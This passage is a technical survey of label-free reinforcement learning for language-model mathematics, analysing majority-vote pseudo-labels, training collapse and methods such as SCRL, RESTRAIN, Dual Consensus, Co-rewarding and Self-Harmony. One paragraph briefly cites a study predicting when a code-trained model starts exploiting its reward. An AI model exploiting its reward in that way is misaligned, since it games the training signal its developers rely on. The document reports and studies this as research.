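| 15 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 30 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| 45 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| 60 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

A smaller check with GPT-4o as the judge gave higher values (79%, 69% and 63% for the first three rounds) but the same downward trend. As the Challenger learned to write harder questions, the filter kept the vote share in the same range, but the labels within that range became less accurate. A vote share of 0.5 therefore did not guarantee any particular label quality.

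Label accuracy alone does not explain the decline either. The 4-billion-parameter model still improved with about half of its labels wrong, whereas a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked at step 15, when 70.6% of its labels were correct. Larger models lasted longer here, contrary to the two size comparisons by He and colleagues. Huang and colleagues suspect that a loss of diversity from training on self-generated data also contributes. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) instead proposes rewarding the question generator when several solvers disagree. This reward depends less on a single model's confidence, though solvers with similar training may share the same errors.

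### When vote share stops measuring difficulty

Training on the majority answer raises its vote share, so a question's measured difficulty changes as the model trains. In the worked example at the beginning, one full update raised the vote share of a wrong majority answer from 0.40 to 0.57. With a threshold of 0.45, the question would count as hard before the update and easy after it, even though the majority answer is still the same wrong one.

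Two experiments show that vote share can stop indicating a question's difficulty when training collapses. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports a run of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025 in which almost every pseudo-label was wrong from the start, yet the vote share climbed towards 1 and validation accuracy fell to zero. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Qwen3-1.7B-Base came to answer nearly every question with "1", so every question had the vote share of an easy one. Its accuracy dropped from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the proportion of questions whose correct answer is 1.

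This problem affects a recomputed minimum share most, because it admits more wrong majorities as the model becomes more confident. A band of 30% to 70% removes such questions only after training has raised their share above 70%. A share measured once on the untrained model cannot drift, but it keeps out questions that the model has since learned to solve. To get the advantages of both, one could admit questions by their initial share and recompute it only to drop those that have become unanimous. Preset levels do not drift either, but their usefulness depends on how accurate the grading is.

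The evidence suggests that filtering delays collapse but does not prevent it. R-Zero filtered its questions in every round and still declined by step 60. The runs on the easiest third of DAPO were too short to show whether filtering prevents collapse or only delays it. A result from outside label-free training is also consistent with delay. *SimHack* (2026) uses a simulator to predict when a model trained on programming tasks will begin to exploit its reward. In real training, question orders chosen with the simulator made the exploitation begin later.

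The incentive to give the same answer to every question is as strong on an easy set as on a hard one, so filtering by difficulty does not remove it. An easy set does make this collapse less likely within a given number of steps, because most of its majority answers are right at first and its updates soon become small. If the updates reach zero before the model collapses, training remains stable, but the model also stops learning.

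## Deciding which majority votes to reward

Filtering the questions before training leaves many doubtful votes, and the votes change as the model learns. A training algorithm can therefore assess each vote during training and reward the majority answer fully, partly or not at all. The assessment is based only on the model's own responses, so it can detect only some of the wrong majority answers.

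### Sampling error and wrong favourites

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two errors in a majority vote. Sampling error occurs when the most common answer in a small group of rollouts differs from the one the model would give most often over a very large number of rollouts. The second error occurs when the model's most frequent answer is itself wrong. More sampling cannot correct this, because the vote already matches that answer.

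More rollouts reduce sampling error quickly. Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, give a bound for questions on which the correct answer is the favourite. If there are $K$ possible answers and $G$ rollouts, and $\Delta$ is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one, then

$$\Pr(\text{the vote is wrong}) \le (K-1)\,e^{-G\Delta^2/2}.$$

The proof compares the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. Each rollout changes the correct answer's lead by +1, −1 or 0, and the average change is at least $\Delta$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of bounded random numbers, then limits the chance that the lead ends at zero or below to $e^{-G\Delta^2/2}$. Summing this limit over the $K-1$ wrong answers gives the bound.

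For 10 possible answers and a margin of 0.3, the bound is about 0.5 at 64 rollouts and below 0.0001 at 256. At 16 rollouts it exceeds 1, so it is uninformative. The true risk is much lower. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.5 and its strongest rival 0.2, a normal approximation gives a risk of about 6% with 16 rollouts and 0.1% with 64. Sampling error is mainly a problem when the margin is small. At a margin of 0.05, the bound doesn't fall below 5% until there are more than 4,000 rollouts.

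If the favourite is wrong, using more rollouts makes the vote more likely to pick it. A wrong favourite with a margin of 0.3 wins a vote among 256 rollouts more than 99.99% of the time. In the earlier example, where the wrong answer started at 0.40 and the correct one at 0.35, the correct answer would win a vote among 16 rollouts about 40% of the time, but a vote among 256 only about 18% of the time.

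This helps reconcile two findings about the number of rollouts. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels*, increasing the rollouts from 16 to 32 and 64 made training on AMC more stable for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, whereas He and colleagues found that training collapsed sooner with more rollouts. More rollouts give a more precise estimate of the model's most likely answer, which helps only where that answer is usually right.

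The method proposed in the same paper addresses only sampling error. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. When the vote share is low, the method gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks the same way the vote does, which tends to make the update smaller. With this method, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 45.8% on AMC and 73.3% on MATH-500, compared with 44.8% and 70.9% for TTRL. When the method used the same setting for strong and weak votes, the scores were 42.0% and 72.3%. By the paper's count, the method matches or beats the best alternative in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, including two ties on AIME 2025 in which every method collapsed.

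### The pull of a weak vote

GRPO adds to the harm that a wrong label can do. If a fraction $f$ of the rollouts gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the advantage of each rewarded rollout is

$$A^{+} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

Each rewarded rollout has an advantage of about 2.65 when 2 of 16 rollouts agree and 0.58 when 12 do. The advantages of the rewarded rollouts add up to 5.3 and 6.9, so a label with two votes influences the training update about three quarters as strongly as a label with twelve.

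A small majority is also much less likely to be right. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 responses per DAPO question from two base models and found that small majorities were usually wrong. Often the majority was wrong but at least one other response was correct, so a model could still learn from the minority. At the lowest vote counts, however, often none of the responses was correct.

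### One vote under three methods

Suppose 16 rollouts give answer A six times, B five times, C three times, and D and E once each. The correct answer is B, but majority voting rewards A. Three methods handle this vote differently.

**SCRL** (selective-complementary reinforcement learning), the method of *What If Consensus Lies?*, accepts the majority answer as a label only if its vote share is at least 0.375 and its vote margin is above 0.125. The share of A is exactly 0.375, but its margin is only 0.0625, so no answer gets a positive label. SCRL then looks for answers to penalize. An answer qualifies if its share is below 0.125 and the average entropy of its responses is at least the average for the question. The entropy condition protects rare answers that the model gives with confidence. The reward for answer $a$ with vote share $p(a)$ is

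$$R(a) = -0.1\,\big(\bar H(a) - \bar H\big) + \begin{cases} p(a) & \text{if } a \text{ is the accepted label,} \\ p(a) - 0.125 & \text{if } a \text{ is penalized,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar H(a)$ is the average entropy of the responses that give $a$ and $\bar H$ the average over all responses. Suppose D and E both qualify. Without the small entropy term, they get −0.0625 and the other answers get 0.

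**RESTRAIN** treats every answer in turn as the label, computes the GRPO loss for each, and adds up the losses with weights that increase with the vote share. The weights follow a Gaussian curve of width $\sigma = 0.5$. Yu and colleagues do not state where the curve is centred. If the centre is a vote share of 1, the weights are 0.31 for A, 0.27 for B, 0.18 for C, and 0.12 each for D and E. Two further rules apply to whole questions:

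- If no answer gets at least three of the 16 votes, all rewards become 0 and every rollout gets an advantage of −1. Here A has six votes, so the rule does not apply.
- A fixed weight multiplies each question's update. It comes from the same curve, applied to the untrained model's vote share. If that share was also 0.375, the weight is 0.46.

**Dual Consensus**, by Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, holds a second vote. After the first 16 rollouts, the algorithm copies the model and takes one small gradient step on the copy to lower the probability of the tokens it was most sure of. The copy then produces 16 more rollouts, after which the algorithm discards it. If $p_0(a)$ and $p_1(a)$ are the shares of answer $a$ in the two votes, the label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean,

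$$S(a) = \frac{2\,p_0(a)\,p_1(a)}{p_0(a) + p_1(a)},$$

which is high only if both shares are. Suppose the copy gives A three times and B six times. Then A scores 0.25 and B 0.34, so B becomes the label and gets a reward of 1. The original majority answer A gets 0.5, and the others get 0. The copy's rollouts enter the update only if the majority's average share over recent steps is above one half, which this example assumes is not the case.

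The table shows the advantage of each rollout under the four rules, leaving out SCRL's entropy term and RESTRAIN's weight for the question.

| Answer | Votes | Majority voting | SCRL | RESTRAIN | Dual Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 6 | +1.29 | +0.38 | +0.08 | 0 |
| B (correct) | 5 | −0.77 | +0.38 | 0.00 | +1.26 |
| C (wrong) | 3 | −0.77 | +0.38 | −0.10 | −1.26 |
| D, E (wrong) | 1 each | −0.77 | −2.65 | −0.08 | −1.26 |

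SCRL doesn't give A a positive label, but A still gains probability along with B and C because GRPO measures every reward against the group's average. GRPO also turns the tiny penalty for D and E into the largest advantage in the table. RESTRAIN almost cancels the update. Only Dual Consensus clearly favours B, and only because B wins the second vote in this example. If A had scored highest over the two votes, the result would have been the same as under majority voting.

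### Scores and ablations

The next table gives average pass@1 in percent. The averages cover six benchmarks for RESTRAIN, eight for Dual Consensus and five for SCRL, so the scores are comparable only within a row. The RESTRAIN and Dual Consensus models trained on about 14,000 DAPO questions. The SCRL models trained on the test questions, using 32 rollouts for each vote. The SCRL paper gives no comparison with known answers.

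| Method | Model | Untrained | TTRL | Method | Ground-truth training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESTRAIN | Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.0 | 42.2 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| RESTRAIN | OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base | 14.2 | 30.6 | 35.8 | 39.6 |
| Dual Consensus | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.3 | 27.8 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| Dual Consensus | Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.0 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 47.8 |
| Dual Consensus | Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.9 | 50.2 | 50.9 | 53.5 |
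| SCRL | Qwen2.5-3B | 23.6 | 33.1 | 34.7 | – |
| SCRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.6 | 41.6 | 49.3 | – |

(For the untrained OctoThinker model, Yu and colleagues print an average of 19.2, but their six scores average 14.2.)

RESTRAIN's near parity with ground-truth training on Qwen3-4B-Base depends on one benchmark. On MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, RESTRAIN scored 80.9% and ground-truth training scored 73.7%. On the four mathematics benchmarks alone, RESTRAIN averaged 46.1%, below ground-truth training's 49.0% but still far above TTRL's 40.0%. Yu and colleagues suggest that training with true answers overfits to mathematics. A change in how the model formats its multiple-choice answers could also explain the MMLU-STEM gap, especially since removing the question weights cut the MMLU-STEM score by 17 points and left the mathematics average almost unchanged.

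Relative gains exaggerate some of these results. The largest gain in Yu and colleagues' abstract, 140.7% on AIME 2025, is a rise from 2.7% to 6.5% on a 30-question exam, or about one more correct answer. In a test-time experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base, Du and colleagues report a 19.7% gain over TTRL on AIME 2024, which is also about one more correct answer.

The baselines differ too. Both groups trained Qwen3-4B-Base on nearly the same questions, but TTRL ended 9.2 points below ground-truth training for Yu and colleagues and only 1.4 points below for Du and colleagues. Dual Consensus therefore had little loss to prevent in Du and colleagues' experiment on this model. They trained for two epochs at a sampling temperature of 0.6, while Yu and colleagues set 20 epochs at 1.0 and saw their TTRL run collapse after 50 steps. Training on easy questions, which had worked well for Shafayat and colleagues,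 averaged only 42.8% in the comparison by Yu and colleagues, barely more than TTRL.

SCRL's 7.7-point lead with Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes mostly from Minerva, a set of physics-based mathematics problems. TTRL peaked at 14.5% on Minerva and then deteriorated, while SCRL reached 41.6%. Without Minerva, the lead is 2.8 points. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL scored 29.5% on Minerva, below TTRL's 31.6%. *What If Consensus Lies?* attributes this to scattered votes, partly because the same correct answer can appear in several numerical or algebraic forms. As a result, SCRL rarely found a majority strong enough to reward. Before tightening a threshold, it is worth checking that the program counts equivalent answers together.

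#### Rejecting weak votes is not enough

In two ablations, refusing to reward weak votes did not help unless the algorithm also applied penalties. Removing the negative labels from SCRL lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score on AIME 2025 from 8.4% to 1.2%, below both TTRL (2.6%) and the untrained model (1.9%). RESTRAIN averaged 41.7% when it ignored low-agreement questions instead of penalizing them, about the same as the 42.1% it averaged with no special rule for them.

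SCRL's reward formula suggests a reason. If a question has neither a positive nor a negative label, only the small entropy term is left in the reward. GRPO's normalization then turns even tiny differences in entropy into full-sized advantages, so the model learns to prefer the answer it gives with the most certainty.

The negative labels were nearly always right during training on AMC. Rare answers are safe to penalize because most possible answers to a question are wrong. On AIME 2025, SCRL scored 4.5 points lower without the thresholds for positive labels and 4.8 points lower without the entropy condition. On the easier AMC, removing the thresholds raised the score slightly, from 41.5% to 41.8%, so strict rules may reject too many good votes when the model is fairly accurate.

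RESTRAIN's penalty probably makes low agreement rarer, whichever answer the model comes to agree on, rather than making the model explore other lines of reasoning as Yu and colleagues intend. The penalty gives −1 to every rollout in a low-agreement group. At least in the first update on a batch, this has the same average effect as a reward of −1 for failing to agree.

#### Sensitivity to the settings

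RESTRAIN needs precise settings. In each of these sweeps with Qwen3-4B-Base, only one setting varied:

| Setting | Lower value | Chosen value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width $\sigma$ of the weighting curve | 0.25: 42.2% | 0.5: 51.0% | 1: 37.0% |
| Penalty for low agreement | 0.1: 44.0% | 1: 51.0% | 2: 39.1% |
| Votes needed to avoid the penalty | 2: 42.5% | 3: 51.0% | 5: 43.0% |

Every neighbouring value gives a score within a few points of TTRL's 42.2%, or below it. This matters because someone without labels has no benchmark scores to help find the right combination, and the best values may differ for another model.

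GRPO's normalization may explain the drop at $\sigma = 1$. The loss for a rare answer carries a small weight but gives that answer a large advantage. In the example vote, with the same assumed centre, a width of 1 would give D and E an advantage of +0.23 each and A −0.04. The model would learn to prefer its rarest answers, which are usually wrong. Giving all answers equal weight strengthens this effect, and Yu and colleagues found that it led to an even earlier collapse than using only the majority answer.

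SCRL was less sensitive to its share threshold over the narrower range tested in its paper. Lowering the threshold from 0.375 to 0.25 reduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 3.8 points on AIME 2025 but by only 0.9 on AMC and 0.8 on MATH-500.

In Dual Consensus, the second vote seems to matter less than the rules for rewards and updates. Du and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B-Base on five benchmarks, where the full method averaged 56.3%. The average was 56.0% with the label from the first vote alone, 55.4% without the partial reward for the original majority, and 53.4% when the copy's rollouts entered every update. The 0.3-point difference between the full method and the first vote alone is too small to show that the second vote improves the result, even though the labels were more accurate than those of TTRL during training. The second vote also doubles the number of rollouts.

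### Confident wrong majorities

All these rules treat strong agreement as evidence that the majority answer is right. Suppose that 13 of 16 rollouts give the same wrong answer, two give the correct one and one gives something else. The majority has a share of 0.81 and a margin of 0.69, so SCRL accepts it as the label. RESTRAIN gives it most of the weight, and if the untrained model was just as confident, the question's update keeps 93% of its size. Under Dual Consensus, the correct answer could win only if the altered copy almost stopped producing the wrong one. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method reinforces the error when both votes pick the same wrong answer. Their proof that it beats majority voting assumes that the gradient step suppresses the wrong majority answer, but that step makes tokens the model is confident in less likely, whether they lead to a right or a wrong answer.

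Stricter thresholds reject more of the close votes, some of them correct, but keep the wrong answers with the largest majorities. Detecting those errors requires information from outside the vote, such as the result of a program that checks the calculation.

Like a recomputed difficulty filter, a threshold becomes less selective as vote shares rise, even for questions where the vote was close at first. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 55% of the time and the correct one 45% of the time. The wrong answer then meets both of SCRL's conditions in about 37% of votes among 32 rollouts, and the correct answer in about 7%. SCRL's runs on AIME went through the questions 80 times, so even if the probabilities stayed the same, the wrong answer would receive a positive label about 30 times and the correct one about six times. In practice, each positive label makes the same answer more likely to receive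 another, so after a few unlucky votes the wrong answer may pass nearly every time.

Updates on other questions can also raise a question's vote share. In SCRL's run on AMC, the proportion of questions with a positive label grew during training and the proportion with negative labels shrank. *What If Consensus Lies?* attributes this to improving reasoning, and the accuracy on AMC supports that. But a collapsing run like the earlier one on AIME 2025 would show the same trend, because nearly every wrong majority there would eventually have met the thresholds.

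RESTRAIN's fixed question weights avoid part of this drift. When Yu and colleagues recomputed the weights during training, the model collapsed after about 100 steps. Without question weights, accuracy dropped sharply after 1,500 steps, but with fixed weights it was still improving at that point. However, if the untrained model was confidently wrong about a question, a fixed weight gives that question too much influence throughout the run.

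## Rewarding agreement across rephrased questions

Rephrasing a question may reveal that the majority answer is wrong, if the error depends on the wording. Sampling more answers to the same wording cannot reveal this. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea by using the majority answer to one wording as the label for rewarding answers to the other.

### Swapping labels between two wordings

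Their method, Co-rewarding-I, has four steps:

1. Before training, a language model rewrites every question with new wording and a new setting but the same mathematics and the same answer.
2. At each training step, the policy answers each version eight times.
3. The algorithm takes a separate majority vote for each version. Call the winners $a$ for the original and $a'$ for the rewrite.
4. Rollouts on the original earn a reward of 1 if they give $a'$, and rollouts on the rewrite earn 1 if they give $a$.

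If $y_i$ are the rollouts on the original, $y'_i$ those on the rewrite, and $r(a, y)$ is 1 when $y$ ends in $a$ and 0 otherwise, the advantages are

$$A_i = \frac{r(a', y_i) - \mathrm{mean}_j\, r(a', y_j)}{\mathrm{std}_j\, r(a', y_j)}, \qquad A'_i = \frac{r(a, y'_i) - \mathrm{mean}_j\, r(a, y'_j)}{\mathrm{std}_j\, r(a, y'_j)}.$$

When both versions have the same majority answer, these rewards are identical to those of ordinary majority voting. The swap changes something only when the majorities differ. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and the model prefers 15 in the original wording but 12 in the rewrite:

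| Wording | Answer | Rollouts | Advantage, majority voting | Advantage, Co-rewarding-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 (wrong) | 5 | +0.77 | −0.77 |
| Original | 12 (correct) | 3 | −1.29 | +1.29 |
| Rewrite | 12 (correct) | 7 | +0.38 | −0.38 |
| Rewrite | 15 (wrong) | 1 | −2.65 | +2.65 |

The original now has the right label, but the rewrite has the wrong one. When the two majority answers differ, they cannot both be right, so at least one wording always gets a wrong label. The net effect can still be good. If an update shifts the answers to both wordings alike, the advantages can be added, and the ten rollouts that give 12 then total −1.23 under majority voting and +1.23 after the swap.

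When there are only two possible answers, the swap favours the majority with the larger vote share, because GRPO moves an evenly split group more than a nearly unanimous one. For example, if all eight rollouts on the rewrite had given 12, none would have matched the label 15, and only the original would have produced an update. Favouring the larger majority helps only if it is more often right.

The swap can block shortcuts tied to surface wording. For example, a model might subtract whenever it reads "how many fewer". If the rewrite avoids that phrase and the model solves the rewritten problem correctly, the shortcut no longer earns a reward. But if the model misremembers a formula, it gives the same wrong answer in every wording, and the swap rewards that answer just as majority voting does.

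The swap also does not remove the reward for giving every question the same answer. The shared shift in Ding's theory moves the answers to both wordings together, so comparing them cannot reveal it. Zhang and colleagues saw this behaviour under ordinary majority voting. When Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 64.1% to 4.9%. On CRUX, a test of reasoning about code that uses a different answer format, it fell only from 53.0% to 52.8%. This supports what Rahman and colleagues' two examples suggested, that the collapse mainly affects the stated answer.

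### Results on two models

Zhang and colleagues trained on the 7,500 competition problems in MATH's training set and on DAPO-14k, the English part of DAPO. They also tested a combined version, Co-rewarding-III, which keeps the swap but takes the majority votes from a slowly updated copy of the model. The table shows the scores, in percent, averaged over MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME 2024.

| Model | Training set | Untrained | Majority voting | Version I | Version III | Ground-truth training |
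|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH | 31.2 | 58.6 | 60.3 | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO-14k | 31.2 | 57.9 | 57.4 | 61.3 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH | 29.8 | 38.8 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 39.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | DAPO-14k | 29.8 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 38.9 | 40.7 |

For Qwen trained on MATH, version I matches ground-truth training on average only because of GSM8K, where it scored 93.7% and ground-truth training scored 87.3%. The untrained model scored 27.8% on GSM8K but 72.4% on the much harder MATH-500, so a large part of the GSM8K gain probably comes from learning to present answers in the expected format. On the other three benchmarks, version I averaged 49.2%, compared with 48.2% for majority voting and 51.3% for ground-truth training. For Llama trained on MATH, both versions beat ground-truth training even when GSM8K is excluded.

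Plain majority voting did better in several comparisons. On AIME 2024, Qwen trained on MATH scored 15.8% with majority voting, 15.1% with version I and 13.3% with version III. Llama trained on DAPO-14k scored 8.7% with majority voting, 7.1% with version I and 8.1% with version III. Each of these gaps amounts to less than one of the exam's 30 problems. The gap was larger on GSM8K, where Qwen trained on DAPO-14k scored 91.7% with majority voting and 88.0% with version I.

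Much of the gain from version I seems to come from having more questions. When Zhang and colleagues applied ordinary majority voting to the originals and rewrites together, without swapping labels, Qwen trained on MATH averaged 59.8% and Llama 40.0%. So the extra questions account for about 1.1 of the 1.7 points that version I gained over majority voting for Qwen, and 1.2 of the 2.0 for Llama.

The rewrites add just as little to version III. On DAPO-14k, Co-rewarding-II, which uses the slow copy without rewriting, averaged 61.3% for Qwen and 39.0% for Llama, practically the same as version III.

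In a test-time experiment on AMC, version I narrowed the range of answers. It raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B to 45.8%, slightly above the 44.4% from majority voting. But pass@64 fell from 75.9% before training to 73.5%, while majority voting reached 85.5%.

### Stability depends on the dataset

For Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k, the main comparison uses majority-voting scores from before the collapse, which average 46.9%. After the collapse, the average is 2.3%. A method that only prevented this collapse would be valuable even if it did not improve the best score.

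Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 labelled problems from the MATH test set to monitor training. When the models trained on MATH, version I remained stable, while majority voting collapsed in several runs. Version I's votes also stayed accurate on questions of difficulty levels 2 to 5, where ordinary majority voting lost the most accuracy. But version I collapsed too when the models trained on DAPO-14k.

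They suggest that the MATH questions can be rewritten in more varied ways. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored the original and rewritten questions on sentence complexity, vocabulary complexity and background detail. Rewriting increased sentence complexity by 9.1% and vocabulary complexity by 4.8% on MATH, compared with 4.2% and 2.0% on DAPO-14k. Background detail increased by nearly the same amount on both. Two datasets are too few to establish this explanation, especially since DAPO-14k has almost twice as many questions and its runs lasted 300 to 330 steps instead of 170 to 220. The DAPO problems are also harder, so more of them probably have a wrong most common answer that stays the same after rewriting. The swap would then catch fewer errors, however varied the rewrites.

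### The quality and cost of the rewrites

The main experiments used Qwen3-32B to write the new versions, a model four times the size of the largest one trained. Zhang and colleagues also tried smaller writers for training Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH:

| Model that rewrites | Rewrites obtained from 7,500 questions | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 7,498 | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7,477 | 59.5% |
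| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,060 | 56.9% |

An 8-billion-parameter writer is nearly as good, but the smallest one does worse than ordinary majority voting on the original questions (58.6%). Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to the loss of training data. The table therefore doesn't separate the effect of having fewer rewrites from the effect of having worse ones. The counts also appear to include all rewrites that came back in usable form, including any that changed the question's answer.

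In one published example, the rewrite is less clear than the original. In the original, Sam earns \$60 for each day he works and loses \$30 for each day he doesn't. He receives \$660 after 20 days, so he missed six. In the rewrite, a contractor earns \$60 "for every day the job is completed on time" and pays a fine of \$30 for each day of delay. The answer is still six, but a model that deducts the fines from 20 full days' pay would get 18.

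A rewrite that changes the answer usually does limited damage. If the model solves both versions correctly and almost never gives one version's answer to the other, no rollout matches its label, so every reward is 0 and GRPO makes no update. The only loss is the wasted computation. The rewrite does more harm when one rollout in eight happens to match, because GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of 2.65.

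Version I doubles the rollouts for each original question from 8 to 16 and uses all of them in the update, so a training step takes roughly twice as much computation. Version III needs 32 rollouts, but the slow copy produces 16 of them, and those require no gradient computation. Both versions also need the rewritten questions, which the larger model has to produce only once.

### One vote over both wordings

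Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Harmony*, avoid the outside writer by having the policy rewrite each question and solve its own version in a single response. They also choose one label for both wordings instead of swapping two. The label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares, the formula that Dual Consensus applies to two copies of a model. The following shares, chosen for illustration, show why the rule matters:

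| Answer | Share, original | Share, rewrite | Sum | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Wrong answer A | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Wrong answer B | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.09 |

Pooling all the votes selects A. Co-rewarding-I gives both wordings a wrong label, B for the original and A for the rewrite. Only the harmonic mean selects the correct answer, because neither wrong answer gets many votes in both wordings.

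Wang and colleagues derive the rule from the assumption that rephrasing a question leaves the probability of the correct answer unchanged but alters the probabilities of wrong ones. As evidence, they report that models keep correct answers across a rephrasing more often than wrong ones. This finding is weaker than the assumption, and some of the difference may arise because models answer easy questions both correctly and consistently. The rule can also favor a wrong answer when the rephrased question is harder to understand. For example, a correct answer with a share of 0.70 on the original question and 0.10 on the rephrased one loses to a wrong answer with 0.30 on both, although the correct answer would win a pooled vote.

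The method ranked first in 28 of 30 test-time settings, and none of its runs failed. With 16 rollouts per wording, it raised Llama-3.1-8B from 60.5% to 91.6% on GSM8K and Qwen3-4B from 60.2% to 78.5% on MATH-500. These runs adapted models to benchmark questions, so they don't show that the method would also prevent collapse in long training on a large dataset such as DAPO.

Rephrasing the question doesn't remove sampling error either. In *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took one correct and one incorrect response to a DAPO question and placed each in 100 different groups of other rollouts. The same response's reward varied widely between groups, under Self-Harmony as well as TTRL. To reduce the effect of this variation, they sample extra rollouts, form many different groups from the pool and average the resulting advantages.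 When different groups produce conflicting advantages, these partly cancel and the question has less influence on the update. This makes an unlucky vote less harmful but does not correct the model when its most likely answer is wrong.

### Several versions of an image and its question

When a question includes a diagram or chart, the image can be varied as well as the wording. *TIMBRE* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) creates four versions of each question by using either the original image or an altered one, and having the model either solve the question directly or rewrite it first. The alteration changes brightness, contrast and saturation and adds noise, but avoids cropping and large rotations, which could destroy the diagram. The model is instructed not to describe the image when rewriting, because any misreading would become part of the question.

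The label is the answer with the highest weighted harmonic mean,

$$H(a) = \left(\sum_{v} \frac{w_v}{p_v(a)}\right)^{-1},$$

where $p_v(a)$ is the share of answer $a$ in version $v$ and the weights $w_v$ add up to one. A small constant added to every count prevents one version from vetoing an answer merely because it never appeared there. Lyu and colleagues prove that $H(a)$ equals the answer's weighted average share divided by one plus a measure of how much the share varies between versions. An answer with less average support can therefore win if its support is steadier, whether or not it is correct.

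The weights are used because an altered image or a rewritten question may hide something the model needs. If an alteration changes the share of the current pseudo-label by $d$ on average, its reliability factor moves gradually towards $e^{-d}$. An average change of 0.2 gives a factor of 0.82, so the altered images would keep 45% of the total weight. Even the largest possible change leaves them 27%, so the adjustment is mild. It also reduces the weight of versions that expose a wrong majority as well as those that obscure the evidence, because both reduce support for the current label.

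Lyu and colleagues tested three Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on six benchmarks. They compared their method with TTRV, which rewards frequent answers to a single presentation, and gave both methods 64 rollouts for estimating the vote and 32 for the update. Their method did better in 16 of 18 model-benchmark pairs on the questions used for training and in 17 of 18 on held-out questions, with average gains of 0.9 and 1.1 points. In an ablation with the 4-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks, replacing the harmonic mean with an ordinary weighted average lowered the score by 1.0 point on the training questions but only 0.1 on the held-out ones.

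The results are more mixed when the trained models are compared with the untrained ones. The trained model scored lower than it had before training in five of the 18 held-out comparisons, including those for all three models on MathVision, a set of competition problems with figures. The largest loss was 1.7 points, for the 8-billion-parameter model on MMMU-Pro Science, where its accuracy on the training questions had risen by 2.6 points.

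## Taking pseudo-labels from a slower copy or from other models

Methods that reword questions still take their labels from the votes of the policy under training. Another safeguard takes the labels from a different model, so that a change in the policy's answers does not immediately change which answers are rewarded. That model can be the untrained policy, a copy of the policy that is updated more slowly, or a model from another developer.

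### Labels fixed before training

Shafayat and colleagues took a majority vote among responses from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, stored the winning answers and trained the model on them. Training was much more stable than with votes from the current policy, and accuracy was comparable. They conclude that updating the labels during training may bring little benefit and can contribute to instability. They report the comparison only as curves. Matching the accuracy of voting with the current policy is also a modest standard, since that method fell well short of ground-truth training on DAPO.

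Fixed labels remove the incentive to give every question the same answer. If 2% of the stored labels are 0, a policy that always answers 0 earns a reward on 2% of the questions. If the labels came from the current policy's votes, it would earn a reward on every question.

Fixed labels don't guarantee that the model learns anything general, though. When He and colleagues trained on frozen votes, accuracy on other questions fell to zero, perhaps because the model had memorized an answer to each training question. Any wrong labels also stay uncorrected throughout training.

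### A copy that follows the policy

Zhang and colleagues developed Co-rewarding-II alongside their method with rephrased questions. It updates the teacher, the model that supplies the labels, during training. At each step, the policy and the teacher each answer a question eight times. The teacher's majority answer is the label, and policy rollouts that match it earn a reward of 1. The teacher's rollouts do not enter the update.

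The teacher starts as a duplicate of the policy. If $\theta_k$ are the policy's parameters at step $k$ and $\tilde\theta_k$ the teacher's, then

$$\tilde\theta_k = \alpha_k\,\tilde\theta_{k-1} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \alpha_{\text{end}} - \frac{\alpha_{\text{end}}-\alpha_{\text{start}}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi k}{K}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of steps in the run. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha_{\text{start}} = 0.99$ and $\alpha_{\text{end}} = 0.9999$. (Their printed formula begins with 1 instead of $\alpha_{\text{end}}$ and would therefore end at exactly 1.) The teacher moves 1% of the way towards the policy at the first steps and only 0.01% at the last.

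With these values, the teacher changes very slowly relative to the length of the runs. In a run of 300 steps, the untrained model still contributes about 22% of the final teacher's parameters, and policies from the second half of training contribute only about 25%. The method needs little extra memory, because the teacher also serves as the reference model for GRPO's KL penalty. Most of the extra computation comes from generating eight additional responses per question.

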